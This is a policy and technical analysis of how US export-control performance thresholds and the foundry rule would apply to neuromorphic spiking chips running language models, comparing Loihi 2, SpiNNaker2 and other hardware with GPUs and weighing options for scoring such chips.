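A threshold based on MACs can therefore limit access to the hardware that trains spiking models, if the buyer has no domestic alternative. It has much less effect on converting existing models into spiking ones. SDLLM's basic method needs no training, and a single modest GPU was enough to add spikes to SpikingBrain-7B. Anyone who can download a capable open model can convert it. Most of the compute goes into training the original model, which its developers have already done on GPUs or similar chips.

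### Laws that count training operations

Some AI laws set thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The models described here are far below both. Training Qwen2.5-7B took about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, and converting it into SpikingBrain-7B added less than 1%.

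How the law would treat a converted version of a much larger model depends on whether it counts the original training. California's definition includes both the original run and later modifications, so conversion would not reset the compute total. The EU also counts training cumulatively. But under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A conversion like SpikingBrain's would use far less than that, so the main duties would stay with the original developer.

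The wording could matter more if someone trained a large model on spiking chips. California counts "integer or floating-point operations", which would include the integer additions these chips perform. The EU threshold counts only floating-point operations, so a developer could argue that those additions don't count toward it.

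## Could a large model run on spiking chips that each fall below the threshold?

A large model could probably run on such chips, but replacing a few GPUs would take thousands of today's chips. Spiking processors keep a model's weights in small memories beside the arithmetic, so a chip runs out of memory long before its TPP gets near a threshold.

### A language model on 24 Loihi 2 chips

*Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Chip* describes a recurrent network called the EGRU, the first language model to run on a neuromorphic chip. The best evidence on a more modern design is from Abreu and colleagues, who reported in March 2025 that they had run a 370-million-parameter model on Loihi 2. They call the model MatMul-free because it avoids ordinary matrix multiplication.

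Its weights are ternary, meaning each is −1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a scale that the whole matrix shares. With inputs of 5, 3 and 2 and weights of +1, 0 and −1, a neuron computes 5 − 2 = 3 without multiplying. About 35% of the weights are zero. The chip can save energy by skipping those, but it can't save memory, because a list of the non-zero weights and their positions would take about 7.5 times as much space as the full matrix.

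The model also has no attention step. Each of its 24 blocks instead keeps a memory of 1,024 numbers and updates each number with every token:

new state = f × old state + (1 − f) × candidate

The network uses the current token to calculate both the candidate and f, which lies between 0 and 1. If the old state is 10, the candidate is 20 and f is 0.9, the new state is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. The memory stays the same size however long the text becomes. A standard transformer must store data about every earlier token. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 2 70B needs 1.3 gigabytes for this data when the text is about 4,000 tokens long, and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. The 42.9 gigabytes alone would fill about 1,800 Loihi 2 chips.

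Abreu and colleagues put one block on each of 24 chips. When the model reads a prompt (a phase called prefill), the chips work like an assembly line, each processing a different token. When the model generates text, it must finish each token before starting the next, so only one chip works at a time.

| Hardware and model | Generating, tokens per second | Generating, millijoules per token | Prefill, tokens per second | Prefill, millijoules per token |
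| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 Loihi 2 chips, MatMul-free 370M | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, Llama-style 400M | 12.8–15.2 | 719–1,200 | 849–3,153 | 6.8–11.7 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, Qwen2 500M | 12.6–15.4 | 785–1,200 | 627–3,861 | 4.4–17.9 |
| H100, MatMul-free 370M | 13.2–13.5 | 9,800–10,100 | 11,400–84,600 | 0.9–6.1 |
| H100, transformer 370M | 20.9–22.9 | 5,500–8,200 | 21,600–60,500 | 3.8–11.3 |

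The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens. Loihi 2 generated text about three times as fast as the Jetson and used roughly half the energy per token. It also generated text faster than the H100, but the H100 was up to 13 times as fast at prefill.

The Loihi 2 figures are partly estimates. The researchers measured the power of the 24 chips directly but calculated the speed from the length of a time step. They had not yet put the first and last layers, which turn words into numbers and back, on the chips. The last layer would need seven more chips. An earlier estimate, scaled up from a single chip, was more optimistic, at 71.3 tokens per second and 59 millijoules per token. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* cites another paper on this kind of model for a fourfold gain in speed and a tenfold energy saving over edge GPUs. Those gains are closer to the single-chip estimate than to the 24-chip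 result.

The GPU results come from processing one request at a time, which is how a phone or robot would use a model but not how a data centre would. The H100 was also surprisingly slow. It can read the 0.74 gigabytes of 16-bit weights in a 370-million-parameter transformer about 4,500 times per second, but it generated at most 23 tokens per second. Software overhead probably took up nearly all the time, so this test is a poor guide to what a well-tuned H100 could do.

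The model is weak, averaging 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 33%. A transformer of the same size with similar training scored 41.1%, and Qwen2-500M, only about a third larger, scored 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues expect Qwen's training procedure would bring the MatMul-free design to a similar level, but they did not test this.

### The sparse successor

*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a version of the same model that sends far fewer non-zero numbers between its layers. A filter in front of every weight matrix sets an activation to zero if its size is below a threshold, and otherwise moves it towards zero by the value of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an activation of 0.3 becomes 0 and one of −2 becomes −1.5. The network learns a separate threshold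 for each matrix, and a penalty during training encourages it to produce zeros.

| Model | MACs skipped | Average on four tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 370M, original | 11% | 41.9% |
| 370M, mild penalty | 64% | 41.2% |
| 370M, strong penalty | 76% | 39.7% |
| 2.7B, original | 12% | 50.6% |
| 2.7B, mild penalty | 62% | 48.5% |

The 370M model with the strong penalty skips 80% of its MACs, not counting the output layer. Guessing would score about 31% on these tests, and the strong penalty removed about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing, though Richter and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small.

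The researchers did not run the sparse model on Loihi 2. They took the speeds that Abreu and colleagues reported and multiplied them by the expected gain:

gain = 1 ÷ (share of MACs that remain) × 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × share of non-zero messages between chips)

For generation, 20% of the MACs and 67% of the messages remain, which gives a gain of 5.4 and a speed of 224 tokens per second. For prefill, the slowest block limits the speed. It keeps 31% of its MACs, so the gain is 3.5 and the speed is 23,200 tokens per second.

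This formula is accurate only if the time for a block falls in proportion to its MACs. At the peak rate that Intel's Hala Point figures imply, a chip would need only about 39 microseconds for one block's MACs, but each prefill step took 151 microseconds. Memory reads, neuron updates and synchronisation presumably account for much of the rest. If only those 39 microseconds shrank, prefill would be about 1.2 times as fast, rather than 3.5. The formula also treats the original model as fully dense, although about a tenth of its MACs already involved zeros that the chips could skip.

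Progress on larger deployments has been slow. Richter and colleagues call the MatMul-free model the only billion-parameter language model on neuromorphic hardware, but the measurements they build on come from the version with 370 million parameters. BrainChip's *Sequora IP* describes a processor design that other companies can license to run generative AI on devices without a network connection. Patel and Singh report that BrainChip has targeted models with about 1.2 billion parameters.

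### The TPP behind these speeds

The throughput figures allow a rough comparison with the US score. The original 370M model performs 307 million MACs per token after skipping zeros, according to Richter and colleagues, or about 345 million before skipping. The output layer accounts for 33 million of these, which leaves about 310 million for the 24 chips, or 13 million each. In prefill, the dense-equivalent rate is therefore

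6,632 tokens per second × 310 million = 2.06 trillion MACs per second

The Loihi 2 version has 16-bit activations, so an ordinary chip doing this work at full efficiency would need a TPP of 2 × 2.06 × 16 = 66.

| Task | Dense-equivalent MACs per second | TPP needed on an ordinary chip | TPP per Loihi 2 chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating | 12.9 billion | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Prefill | 2.06 trillion | 66 | 2.7 |
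| Generating, sparse model (projected) | 69 billion | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| Prefill, sparse model (projected) | 7.2 trillion | 230 | 9.6 |

These figures describe work done, whereas the legal score depends on peak speed. The sparse model was trained with 8-bit activations, so its two TPP figures would halve if the chips also ran it at 8 bits.

With 16-bit spikes at full speed, 24 Loihi 2 chips would have a total TPP of about 250, one sixty-third of an H100's. But their throughput was one thirteenth of the H100's in the prefill test that suited the H100 best, and they generated text faster than it did. TPP therefore understated what the chips could do with this small model, partly because neither the model nor the software used the H100 well.

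### From 370 million parameters to a trillion

Dividing 370 million parameters by 24 chips gives about 15 million per chip. This is a slight overestimate, since the first and last layers were not on the chips. The next table is based on the assumptions that a larger model would have the same number of parameters per Loihi 2 chip, that each chip has a TPP of 5.3, and that each draws about 1 watt, as in the prefill test.

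| Parameters | Loihi 2 chips | Machines the size of Hala Point | Total TPP | Power | Silicon area, in H100 dies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 470 | 0.4 | 2,500 | 0.5 kW | 18 |
| 70 billion | 4,700 | 4 | 25,000 | 4.7 kW | 180 |
| 1 trillion | 67,000 | 58 | 353,000 | 67 kW | 2,500 |

A Loihi 2 network can connect at most 16,384 chips, so the largest model it could hold would have about 250 billion parameters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model would fill about 47,000 chips, because training needs far more memory per parameter.

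The speed of the larger machine is harder to predict. In the 24-chip test, a token took about one millisecond to pass through each block. If a 70-billion-parameter model had 80 blocks, as Llama 2 70B does, and each block still took a millisecond, the machine would generate about 12 tokens per second for one user. An H100 can read 70 gigabytes of 8-bit weights 48 times per second, which limits it to 48 tokens per second. The gains that Richter and colleagues project from sparsity would raise the Loihi 2 figure to about 67, so the spiking machine would keep its lead in generating text at this size only if it achieved most of those gains.

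In prefill, each chip would have about as much work per token as in the 24-chip test, so the whole machine might again process about 6,600 tokens per second. One H100 could match that speed at 47% of its peak 8-bit rate. The Loihi 2 machine would draw nearly seven times as much power as the H100 and use 180 times as much silicon. With the projected gains from sparsity, it would match three or four H100s.

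Intel supplies Loihi 2 for research and doesn't publish a price, so silicon area is the best available guide to its cost. Intel also makes the chip with an advanced process that a country under export controls may not be able to buy or copy. Chips made with older processes store less in the same area. SpiNNaker2, a 22-nanometre chip, has about 19 megabytes of core memory on 102 square millimetres, about a quarter as much per square millimetre as Loihi 2.

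### A chip designed for the job

Loihi 2 is a small research chip, and the MatMul-free model used it inefficiently. The 13 million ternary weights in a block would take up 3.3 of the chip's 24 megabytes of memory if stored at two bits each. A designer who wanted to run large models could build a much bigger chip and fill nearly all its memory with weights.

A Loihi 2 chip enlarged to the practical limit of 858 square millimetres, with the same proportions of memory and arithmetic, would have a TPP of about 146 and about 660 megabytes of memory, enough for 2.7 billion ternary weights. A 70-billion-parameter model would fit on 27 of these chips, and a trillion-parameter model on about 380. The chip counts would roughly double if neuron states, programs and routing data took up half the memory.

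The 27 chips would have a total TPP of about 3,900, a quarter of an H100's. If they ran a network as sparse as the 370M model with the strong penalty, and lost no time to overhead, they could do about as much work as one fully busy H100. No single chip would come near a threshold. But the machine would need 28 times as much advanced silicon as the H100, and someone would first have to train a capable 70-billion-parameter model that was ternary and very sparse.

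Message handling and synchronisation between chips probably matter more than link bandwidth. In the 24-chip test, each chip passed only 1,024 numbers to the next at each time step, or about 4 kilobytes at 32 bits each. A Hala Point chip's share of the machine's link bandwidth, about 4.3 gigabytes per second, would carry that in about one microsecond. But the time step doubled, from 72 microseconds on one chip to 151 on 24.

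Abreu and colleagues expect larger models to scale well because the slowdown stopped growing after about five chips. In their 24-chip test, however, each chip held a complete block and sent its results to one neighbour. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each block would be spread over about 58 Loihi 2 chips, which would all need the same inputs and have to synchronise several times per block. The test gives little information about how long that would take.

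A machine with recurrent layers could batch users by having each chip process a different user's token at the same time. At best, it would generate text across all users at the prefill rate, which is 160 times the single-user rate. Each user would need only 1,024 stored numbers per block, so 160 users would take a few hundred kilobytes on each chip. The neuron programs would have to switch between users, which the published tests did not try.

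Batching affects sparsity differently when a chip reads its weights from outside memory. Wu, Ruah and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models*, analysed models that produce a block of several tokens at a time by gradually filling in blanks. A row of weights has to be loaded if even one token in the block sends a spike on the corresponding input at any time step. If spikes are independent, the share of rows to load is

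1 − (sparsity)^(tokens × time steps)

With 80% sparsity and eight time steps, the chip has to load 83% of the rows for one token and 99.9% for four tokens. With 95% sparsity, it loads 34% for one token and 81% for four. Sparsity still reduces the number of additions, but most of the saving in memory traffic disappears. The same problem arises when a GPU processes many users' requests together, because each request has zeros in different places.

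Wu and colleagues compared two imaginary chips, one that keeps its weights in on-chip memory and one like a GPU. They assumed that the first performs 20 trillion operations and reads 30 trillion bits per second, and that the second performs 300 trillion operations and reads 8 trillion bits per second. If these are 16-bit operations, the chips have TPPs of 320 and 4,800. By their formula, memory speed limits both chips when they generate text for one user with a dense model. The chip with the lower TPP would be almost four times as fast if the whole model fit in its memory.

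The researchers' own model translated German into English and had only about 250 million parameters. They simulated its spikes on a GPU and used the formula to estimate its speed. On the hypothetical on-chip system, spiking made generation faster and translations only slightly worse, but the two sparsest versions gained nothing from blocks longer than four tokens.

### How much work a chip would have to skip

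An H100 has 9.9 times the TPP of a chip at the 1,600 threshold. To match an H100 running at full capacity, a chip just under that threshold would have to do only one operation for every 9.9 dense MACs on the H100, skipping 90% of the work. The TPP limit can be higher if the chip has a low performance density.

| TPP must stay below | Further condition | Operations allowed per dense MAC | Work to skip |
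| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 | None | 0.10 | 90% |
| 2,400 | Density below 3.2, or at least 750 square millimetres | 0.15 | 85% |
| 4,800 | Density below 1.6, or at least 3,000 square millimetres | 0.30 | 70% |

The areas apply to chips at the TPP limit. An area of 3,000 square millimetres would take at least four of the largest practical dies in one package. A chip made entirely with an older, planar process probably avoids the density tests, but a Tianjic chip enlarged to the practical size limit would reach a TPP of only 712.

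The calculation assumes that both chips have the same precision and utilisation. If the spiking chip had half the GPU's utilisation, it would have to skip 95% of the work to match the GPU while staying below a TPP of 1,600. If the network ran for four time steps, even a chip with equal utilisation would need a firing rate of about 2.5%. The target also rises with each GPU generation. To match a B200, a chip would have to skip 96% of the work at a TPP of 1,600 and 87% at 4,800.

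Published networks fall short of most of these limits.

| Network | Operations per dense MAC |
| --- | --- |
| Intel's test network for Hala Point, fed with random noise | 0.01 |
| Sparse MatMul-free model, 370M, strong penalty | 0.24 |
| BiSpikCLM-1.3B, two time steps | 0.38 |
| Sparse MatMul-free model, 2.7B, mild penalty | 0.39 |
| *Matterhorn* version of Llama 2 7B, moderately widened silent range | 0.57 |
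| SpikingBrain-7B | 1.13 |
| SDLLM version of Qwen2.5-14B, eight time steps | 1.7 |

Only the 370M model is both sparse enough to meet the easiest limit and capable enough to be useful. The more capable models in the table are the least sparse, partly because Richter and colleagues did not try the strong penalty on their larger 2.7B model. Under the mild penalty, that model skipped almost as much as the 370M one.

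If a chip could skip the 35% of ternary weights that are zero, as well as the zero activations, the strong-penalty model would need about 0.15 operations per dense MAC, close to the limit for a TPP of 2,400. But the chip would have to find the non-zero weights without reading the others, and storing their positions takes much more memory.

Lower precision is a more dependable way to get more work from a given TPP. A chip that handles only 4-bit numbers can perform 200 trillion MACs per second with a TPP of 1,600, because 2 × 200 × 4 = 1,600. An H100 performs 990 trillion MACs per second at 8 bits and gains no speed from 4-bit numbers. If the model tolerated the lower precision, the 4-bit chip would have to skip 80% of the work to match the H100, instead of 90%. This advantage does not depend on spikes, and newer GPUs that run faster at 4 bits share it.

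### Reasons to expect better chips

The brain is the main reason to think a very sparse machine could be highly capable. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend 10 to 15 years developing a new chip architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one, with the brain's 20 watts as the benchmark.

If the brain has 100 trillion synapses and its neurons fire once per second on average, it performs 100 trillion synaptic operations per second. Counting each operation as an 8-bit MAC gives a rough TPP of 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600, about a tenth of an H100's. Estimates of both synapse count and firing rate vary widely, so the true figure could be many times higher or lower.

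The brain combines this modest rate of operations with an enormous memory, which spiking chips lack. Hala Point has 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts, according to Flaherty's *Intel breaks a billion neurons for world's largest neuromorphic computing system*. Holding 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 such machines, which could draw 2 megawatts, or 100,000 times as much as the brain. Engineers also don't know how to train an artificial network that is as sparse as the brain and equally capable.

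Mixture-of-experts models are sparse and already work at scale. The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* reports that SpiNNcloud, the company behind SpiNNaker2 systems, considers these models well suited to its hardware because only part of the network runs for each input. This reduces the arithmetic, but all the experts have to stay in memory. The open model Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters, of which 12.9 billion are active for each token. At 15 million parameters per chip, it would occupy about 3,100 Loihi 2 chips, and fewer than 900 would be useful for any one token.

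GPUs also benefit from mixtures of experts, because they can skip whole matrices and the remaining ones are still dense. Scattered zeros give event-driven chips an advantage, because GPUs handle them poorly. Richter and colleagues note that some GPU software exploits these zeros, but often with much smaller gains than the number of zeros would suggest.

Denser memory would help more than additional sparsity. In *CHIPSMORE*, Chong, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that calculates inside its memory, partly with resistive memory cells, which store a weight as an electrical resistance. It ran Mistral-7B up to 2.38 times as fast as an H100, with 27 times the energy efficiency. The system does not use spikes. Some of its arithmetic is analogue, and it is unresolved whether and how TPP counts analogue units.

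### Ordinary chips below the threshold

A developer could avoid the thresholds more easily with ordinary chips than with spiking ones. About ten of IBM's NorthPole chips, which fall just outside both tiers, have the same total TPP as an H100 and can use it without sparsity. A GPU cut into ten pieces would also stay below the thresholds. Either set of chips would run existing models and software with fewer changes than the roughly 3,000 Loihi 2 chips needed to match that total.

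Memory chips with built-in arithmetic can have a far lower TPP still when used for inference. Patel and Singh describe a chip from the Korean company SK Hynix that performs a trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 16. It can read a trillion bytes per second internally, almost a third of an H100's memory bandwidth. A prototype that combines several of these chips generated about 330 tokens per second for a single request with OPT-6.7B. It was eight times as fast as the 24 Loihi 2 chips while running a model 18 times as large.

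These memory chips do too little arithmetic to train a model or to process long prompts quickly, so engineers usually pair them with a GPU or another processor. But they show that a low-scoring chip can generate text well without spikes or sparsity.

Ordinary chips can also skip zeros. Moffett AI, a company in Shenzhen, sells inference chips built to do this and has raised nearly 2 billion yuan in two recent funding rounds (Peddie 2026, *Moffett bets inference on sparsity with Antoum 2.0*). Its planned second chip has 512 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion 4-bit parameters, and is meant for models of that size. Such a model would take about 67,000 Loihi 2 chips. The zeros that Moffett's chip skips would not count towards its TPP, as with a spiking chip.

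## How could an export rule count spiking chips, and what would each method miss?

Regulators could score spiking chips by their peak rate of synaptic operations, by the dense computation those operations replace, by their speed on a standard model or by their on-chip memory. They could also leave the formula unchanged and rely on provisions that don't use multiply-accumulate operations. Today's spiking chips would score low by most of these methods, so the choice matters mainly for larger chips that nobody has built yet.

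The table shows the methods applied to three spiking chips, an H100 and an imaginary camera chip. The camera chip performs 10 billion 8-bit synaptic operations per second, has one megabyte of memory and is made with an older, planar process.

| Measure | Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker2 | Tianjic | H100 | Camera chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak rate, as TPP | 5.3 | 46.7 | 12.0 | 15,840 | 0.16 |
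| TPP adjusted for zeros skipped on the sparse 370M language model | 22 | 46.7 | 12 to 50 | 15,840 | 0.7 |
| Prompt tokens per second per chip, original 370M model | 276 | no result | no result | up to 84,600 | too small to run it |
| On-chip memory (megabytes) | 24 | 19 | about 10 | 50 | 1 |
| Transistors (billions), for the foundry rule | about 4 | not covered | not covered | 80 or more | not covered |

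The second row assumes that SpiNNaker2's MAC arrays and the H100 cannot skip scattered zeros. It gives a range for Tianjic because it is unclear whether that chip can skip them. The H100's memory figure covers only its largest cache.

### Peak synaptic operations

The simplest change would be to add a note to 3A090 saying that each synaptic operation counts as one MAC at the chip's peak rate. For a chip with a clock, officials could check the exporter's figure against the circuit design. For Loihi 2, a laboratory would have to repeat Timcheck and colleagues' timing test with 8-bit weights.

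A chip would need 100 trillion 8-bit synaptic operations per second to reach a TPP of 1,600, so this method would be very unlikely to catch a sensor chip. But it doesn't count the operations a chip skips. A maker could also lower the score by using narrower weights or switching off some cores.

CPUs have already raised similar problems. In 2024, CSET found that some had reached the AI-chip thresholds because designers had added circuits for multiplying matrices. Three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip appeared to need a full licence for China, and 13 Intel Xeon processors appeared to need an expedited one. The Bureau of Industry and Security had left CPUs off the list of chip types in 3A090 but included them in 3A991.p. This suggests that it either did not mean to control them or did not expect them to reach the thresholds so soon, though it had not said which.

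CPU makers rarely publish operation rates, so CSET had to calculate most of the scores. Exporters would have to do the same without knowing whether to use a processor's base clock speed or its faster boost speed. CSET expected American companies to respond by disabling the matrix circuits in chips for China. Intel had disabled a vector extension on its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first through microcode and later by physically fusing it off. A rule for spiking chips should probably recognize only physical limits, because a buyer might be able to reverse a software limit.

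### The dense work a chip replaces

A dense-equivalent score would count skipped work, but it depends heavily on the network. At its peak synaptic rate, Loihi 2 would score 530 on the very sparse network that Intel used to test Hala Point, 22 on the sparse 370M model and 0.8 on the 32-step SDLLM model. (Intel's published figure for the Hala Point test works out to 139 because the system ran at about a quarter of its peak.) Officials would therefore have to choose the same reference network for all chips. If that network's weights had the fixed pattern of zeros that recent GPUs can exploit, the H100's score would double to about 31,700.

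Letting makers choose the network could bring harmless products under the rule. A hypothetical camera chip monitoring an empty corridor might process only one connection in 10,000, because almost nothing changes between frames. It would then have a dense-equivalent TPP of 1,600. 3A090 would still exclude the chip if its maker did not design or market it for data centres, but the score would be a very poor measure of its usefulness for AI.

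An independent laboratory could run the reference network, but it would need the maker's software. A maker who wanted a low score could submit software that skips few zeros and release a better version after the test.

Officials could reduce this problem by giving synaptic operations a fixed weight. They did something similar when they replaced composite theoretical performance (CTP), a computer score they had used for more than a decade. Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that CTP was hard to calculate and ranked computers badly. CTP counted the operations on short numbers that cheap processors had begun to perform for multimedia, so it overstated those processors' scientific capability by up to a factor of two. It also understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers and were more important for national security.

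The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only 64-bit floating-point operations. It multiplies their peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. Under the 2006 threshold of 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, a vector machine could perform up to about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a non-vector machine up to 2.5 trillion. Officials based the weights on benchmark results and an analysis of applications, but an exporter needed only the peak rate and the type of processor to calculate APP.

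Officials could set one weight for all synaptic operations on spiking chips, based on a single round of tests on several networks. Results from the language models discussed earlier give weights between about 0.1 and 4. Even a weight of 100, which Intel's Hala Point test would support, leaves Loihi 2 far below 1,600. The weight would be wrong for many networks, but a chipmaker could not change it by altering software.

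The 2006 change also shows how quickly a score can become outdated. Officials stopped counting operations on short numbers, which AI chips now rely on. A chip with no 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero, however well it runs a neural network. Changing the score was also slow. The Departments of Defense and Energy assessed benchmarks in 2004, the Wassenaar Arrangement (a group of 40 countries that coordinated export controls) agreed on APP in December 2005, and the US rule followed in April 2006.

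### Speed on a standard model

Instead of counting operations, officials could measure how fast a chip runs a particular model. The result would depend heavily on the task. Based on results from Abreu and colleagues, about 300 Loihi 2 chips would match the H100's best speed at reading prompts, but only eight would match its speed at generating text for one user with the same model. Matching the H100's TPP would take about 3,000. The H100 ran this small model inefficiently, which makes Loihi 2 look better in these speed comparisons. An official test would similarly understate the capability of any chip with immature software.

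A test like this would exclude most sensor chips because they cannot hold a language model. But no single Loihi 2 can hold even the 370M model, and Tianjic would need at least 37 chips to store its weights. Officials would have to test a whole machine and divide the result among its chips, whereas the thresholds in 3A090 apply to each integrated circuit separately.

Under the January 2026 rule, independent American laboratories already confirm the specifications of some chips before export. Those laboratories would need to do much more work to get a language model running well on an unfamiliar processor than to confirm specifications, and they would depend on the maker's help. A maker that wanted a low score would have little reason to provide good software.

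Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, suggest measuring energy per inference instead of counting operations. They want regulators to require makers of chips for small devices to publish the energy needed for one output on a standard benchmark. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to recognise a handwritten digit, against 10 to 30 millijoules for GPUs. These figures would help buyers but make a poor export threshold, because low energy use on a small task shows that a chip is efficient, not that it could run a large model. Under such a threshold, tiny sensor chips could look like the most sensitive products.

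### On-chip memory and bandwidth

Memory limits today's spiking chips more than arithmetic does, so a rule could reasonably measure memory capacity. A model with a trillion ternary weights needs at least 250 gigabytes, whether its operations are additions or multiplications. A foundry could check capacity from the chip's layout, and a laboratory could check it by writing data to the chip and reading it back. A maker could not cut the machine's total memory much without shrinking the largest model it can hold.

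Buyers could easily avoid a memory limit on each chip by using more chips, and a limit on the whole machine would also cover ordinary computers. Some of AMD's server processors have more than 1.1 gigabytes of cache each, as much as 48 Loihi 2 chips. About 220 of these processors together have 250 gigabytes, and a company might use that many to run databases. Officials could count only memory that stores neural-network weights, but software determines what most memory stores.

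Bandwidth is even harder to define, because officials would have to decide which internal links to count. Kashif and colleagues give 13 terabytes per second for IBM's non-spiking NorthPole chip, close to Loihi 2's figure. But a fair comparison with an H100 would have to include the GPU's caches and registers as well as its DRAM. Before 2006, officials considered adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the computer score. They rejected all the alternatives available at the time because each was hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

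The DRAM limit in the January 2026 rule and the interconnect bandwidth that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to state both avoid some of these difficulties, but both leave out traffic within a die. The interconnect figure covers the chip's inputs and outputs but also excludes links to other chips in the same package. Applicants must also report peak power consumption at maximum TPP, which might help officials notice an unusual design but does not measure what the chip can do.

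### What the foundry rule already covers

If officials did not change the formula, the foundry rule of January 2025 would still cover some large spiking chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule because designers could misstate a chip's performance, and foundries often could not check the claim from a design file. But a foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and can confirm the number of transistors with the company that packages the chip.

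The rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company must presume that such a chip belongs in the upper tier of 3A090 and is for data centres. As first written, the rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on an approved list or has temporary "authorized" status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
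- An approved packaging company gives the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The rule estimates the transistor count by multiplying the die area by the density that the process allows. At roughly 120 million transistors per square millimetre, Loihi 2 has about 4 billion. An enlarged version would reach 30 billion at about 250 square millimetres. At that count, the foundry would have to presume that the chip was controlled, even though its TPP would be only about 43, far below the 1,600 in 3A090.

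This would mostly affect designers without approval. Intel and IBM are on the approved list, and an approved designer can overcome the presumption by attesting to a chip's TPP and performance density. Both figures again depend on what counts as a MAC. Spiking designs also benefit from the higher limits for chips without high-bandwidth memory, because they keep their weights on the die. An earlier warning sign for foundries was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. CSET criticised it because CPUs rarely have such memory.

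A designer could avoid the presumption by using an older process, such as those used for SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic, or by splitting the design across separate packages. Without a list of approved companies, the rule would also cover many harmless products, because large laptop and network processors can exceed 30 billion transistors. Apple and Cisco are on the list, but a new company making similar chips would have to seek approval or a licence.

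The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) confirmed in its mid-year review that the rule is still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already extended the authorised-designer arrangement to 31 December 2026. Until then, designers based in Taiwan and certain partner countries can qualify if they supply information for the foundry to report. After that, they must also apply for approval, and their temporary status lasts only 180 days.

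In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries where advanced AI chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this affects designers who are neither approved nor authorised. The Korean newspaper article by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that the change sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies. The change was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. But it could also make it harder for a start-up in an affected country to show that a small sensor chip it designs on an advanced process is harmless.

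Two older entries on the control list name neural hardware and have no performance threshold. Entry 3A001.a.9 covers "neural network integrated circuits", and 4A004 covers "neural computers", which it defines partly by the hardware's ability to change the weights of its connections based on earlier data. Loihi 2 can learn while it runs, so it fits that definition quite well, but so would a cheap chip that learns to recognise its owner's voice. Read literally, 3A001.a.9 would also cover the neural-network circuits in ordinary phone processors, which American companies sell widely in China. Officials could use these entries to control spiking chips without calculating a TPP, but they would first have to explain which chips the entries cover.

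### Who has taken a position?

Very few people appear to have taken a public position on how export rules should treat neuromorphic chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security briefly had a formula for spiking units in 2022, but doesn't appear to have explained how its current formula applies to them. Intel, IBM, BrainChip and SpiNNcloud don't appear to have said publicly how they would calculate TPP for a spiking chip either.

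Kashif and colleagues are an exception, arguing that export controls based on compute "may entirely miss neuromorphic chips" and calling for rules that take a chip's architecture into account. Their main example does not support this very well. They compare 16 NorthPole cards with an H100 on a 3-billion-parameter language model and report that the NorthPole cards were about 73 times as energy efficient. But the NorthPole system served 28 requests at once and the H100 only one, and GPUs are far more efficient when they serve many users together.

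NorthPole also performs ordinary MACs, so the US formula counts its computing power. The 16 cards have a total TPP of 25,600, about 1.6 times an H100's. The argument applies better to chips that handle only binary spikes, because it is unclear what counts as a MAC on those chips.

China's research into brain-inspired computing gives the issue some strategic importance. The research is part of the country's national brain project, and Chinese researchers have built Tianjic, Darwin Monkey and the SpikingBrain models. In a 2020 report, William Hannas and colleagues described a Chinese national effort to merge AI with neuroscience and recommended that the US government monitor foreign science through open sources. No US official appears to have cited these programmes as a reason to change the TPP formula.

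Changing the formula could restrict China's purchases of foreign spiking chips and its use of foreign foundries, but it would have little effect on chips that Chinese companies design and make at home. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Chinese foundry SMIC was already making 7-nanometre phone processors in 2023. A spiking chip made in China would, however, compete for domestic production capacity with GPUs, which already run the best models.

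### Acting now or waiting

The best case for acting now is for a small clarifying note that counts each synaptic operation as one MAC. Exporters could then calculate a score, and the note would not require a licence for any of the spiking chips discussed here. It would also prevent a future maker from claiming that a very large chip has no TPP because the chip only performs additions. Officials could settle this before companies had products and revenue at stake, which they did not manage with CPUs.

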